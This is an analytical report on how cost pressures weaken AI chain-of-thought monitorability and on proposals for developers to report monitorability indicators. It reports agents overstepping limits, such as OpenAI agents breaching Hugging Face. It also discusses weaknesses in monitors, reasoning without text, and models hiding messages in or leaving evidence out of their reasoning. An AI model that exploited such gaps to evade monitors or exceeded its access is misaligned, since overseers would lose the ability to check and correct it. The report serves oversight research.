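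Customers of closed models pay for reasoning that they usually can't read, so it is mainly the provider who can use it as evidence for oversight. A customer who lowers the effort setting gets the whole saving but bears only part of the loss in oversight.

### How saving money can weaken oversight

Monitoring costs money and usually produces nothing a customer can see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all uses of Astra that involve tools, "with significant compute cost". A company under pressure to cut costs could instead check a sample, use a weaker monitor, or show the monitor less of the record. In OpenAI's earlier experiments, monitors generally performed better when they were more capable and reasoned for longer, so a cheaper monitor would probably be less effective.

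In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). Davies and Bearman don't suggest that OpenAI had left the monitoring off to save money. Soaring computing costs are also straining the outside researchers who test frontier models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

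Efficiency also favors designs that reason without text. A conventional model has to turn its intermediate results into words before it can build on them over many steps. Researchers have built experimental models that pass internal numbers between steps, which saves the compute needed to write tokens but leaves no text for a monitor to read. Davies and Bearman note that nobody has confirmed such a design in a frontier model. Press reports suggest that Astra runs part of its network repeatedly, which would let it do more reasoning between words, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

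A model that does nearly all of its reasoning internally would have a very low waste figure because it would produce hardly any reasoning text to judge. Anyone comparing it with an ordinary model should therefore consider how much oversight is lost as well as how much the customer saves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests studying hybrids that do some of their reasoning internally and keep the rest visible.

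People disagree about whether longer text is safer. One argument against length penalties is that a model that learns to choose its words carefully may also learn to choose words that avoid suspicion. A counterargument is that longer text gives a model more room to hide a message, because it can put a smaller part of the message in each word. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning in ordinary text, so at present, models leaving evidence out of their text seems a more pressing problem than models secretly encoding it.

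### Confirmations and repeated checks

Some behaviors that look wasteful exist for a person's benefit. When an agent asks for permission to delete a folder, it adds a turn and makes the user wait, and almost every user may say yes. An automated test with a simulated user who always agrees would classify every such request as removable.

Adding a turn to ask for confirmation partway through the 40-turn run cost 1.8 cents, or 22.5 cents if the cache expired while the agent waited for the user's answer. Half a minute of the user's time at $60 an hour adds 50 cents, for a total of up to about 73 cents. If a wrong deletion would cost $500, asking pays for itself when it prevents more than about one wrong deletion per 700 requests. Requiring confirmation makes more sense for deletions and payments than for opening a file.

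A few refusals may prevent most of the damage, so a low refusal rate isn't enough to justify removing confirmation requests. But users who approve every request without reading it provide no protection, and they might read more carefully if there were fewer requests. An operator can test whether users are reading by occasionally inserting a request they ought to refuse, where approving it does no harm.

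It can be hard to tell whether a confirmation was necessary. One test in the Astra system card checks whether agents get consent before certain actions, and the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation required it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor also failed to track whether approval came before the agent ran the code. A judge that flags wasteful steps would probably make similar mistakes, so people should write the rules for consent in advance and exclude consent steps from automatic pruning.

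Rerunning a test on unchanged code usually gives neither the agent nor the overseer new information. But a final test after the last edit is worth keeping even if the agent's work is already correct, because it lets a reviewer confirm the result without relying on the agent's report. For irreversible actions, a check by a separate program or person is worth more than another check by the same agent, which may repeat its mistake.

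### Proposals for reporting on monitorability

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) says that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Outsiders have trouble following these changes because developers use different tests and keep most of the underlying data private. Davies and Bearman propose that every frontier developer report five indicators.

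| Indicator | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests that look for different failures |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviors that evade the monitoring system |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone |

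They found that none of the published reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered all five indicators, but each indicator appeared in at least one company's reports, so the proposal seems feasible. Uplift is the most useful indicator for decisions about cost because it measures how much the reasoning that customers pay for helps overseers. If uplift fell to zero, there would be little reason to preserve reasoning text for monitors. Developers would help buyers most by reporting uplift for each effort setting, since a model may be easy to monitor at high effort and much harder to monitor at the cheaper setting a buyer chooses.

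In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the AI safety research organization Redwood Research asks developers to report how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything, have outsiders verify the figure, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. A developer that accepts a model whose reasoning is harder to read because it is cheaper to run would then have to justify that choice in public.

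The main objection is that preserving monitorability could put a company at a disadvantage, because a rival that doesn't preserve it could charge less or offer a more capable model. Disclosure could also let competitors learn about a model's design or use its raw reasoning to train their own models, so both proposals would give the sensitive material only to selected outsiders.

Davies and Bearman argue that shared reporting would ease the competitive problem by assuring each company that the others are accepting the same burden. They concede that Astra is evidence against relying on reputation alone, since OpenAI disclosed the decline in its system card, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. In the same card, OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. The Frontier Model Forum, an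 industry body, suggests that developers might give up a slight gain in capability to keep reasoning readable, but adds that other considerations may override this.

Whether developers can hold to such restraint will depend on how much efficiency they give up. In an informal survey of people in technical AI safety, the typical guess was that models that reason without text would eventually be ten times as efficient as models that reason in text, though answers varied widely. One of the people who ran the survey was unsure that coordination would work, and thought that models that reason without text would probably win out if they were more than about three times as efficient. Another worry was that if an agreement held for a few years and then collapsed, capabilities could jump suddenly as companies rushed to apply their full computing power to the designs they had avoided.

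Better training could reduce the monitorability tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training directly for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had already declined, but leaves open whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. A company also loses less by abandoning a hard-to-monitor design at the prototype stage than after building a product on it, so Redwood wants the reports to cover unreleased models too.
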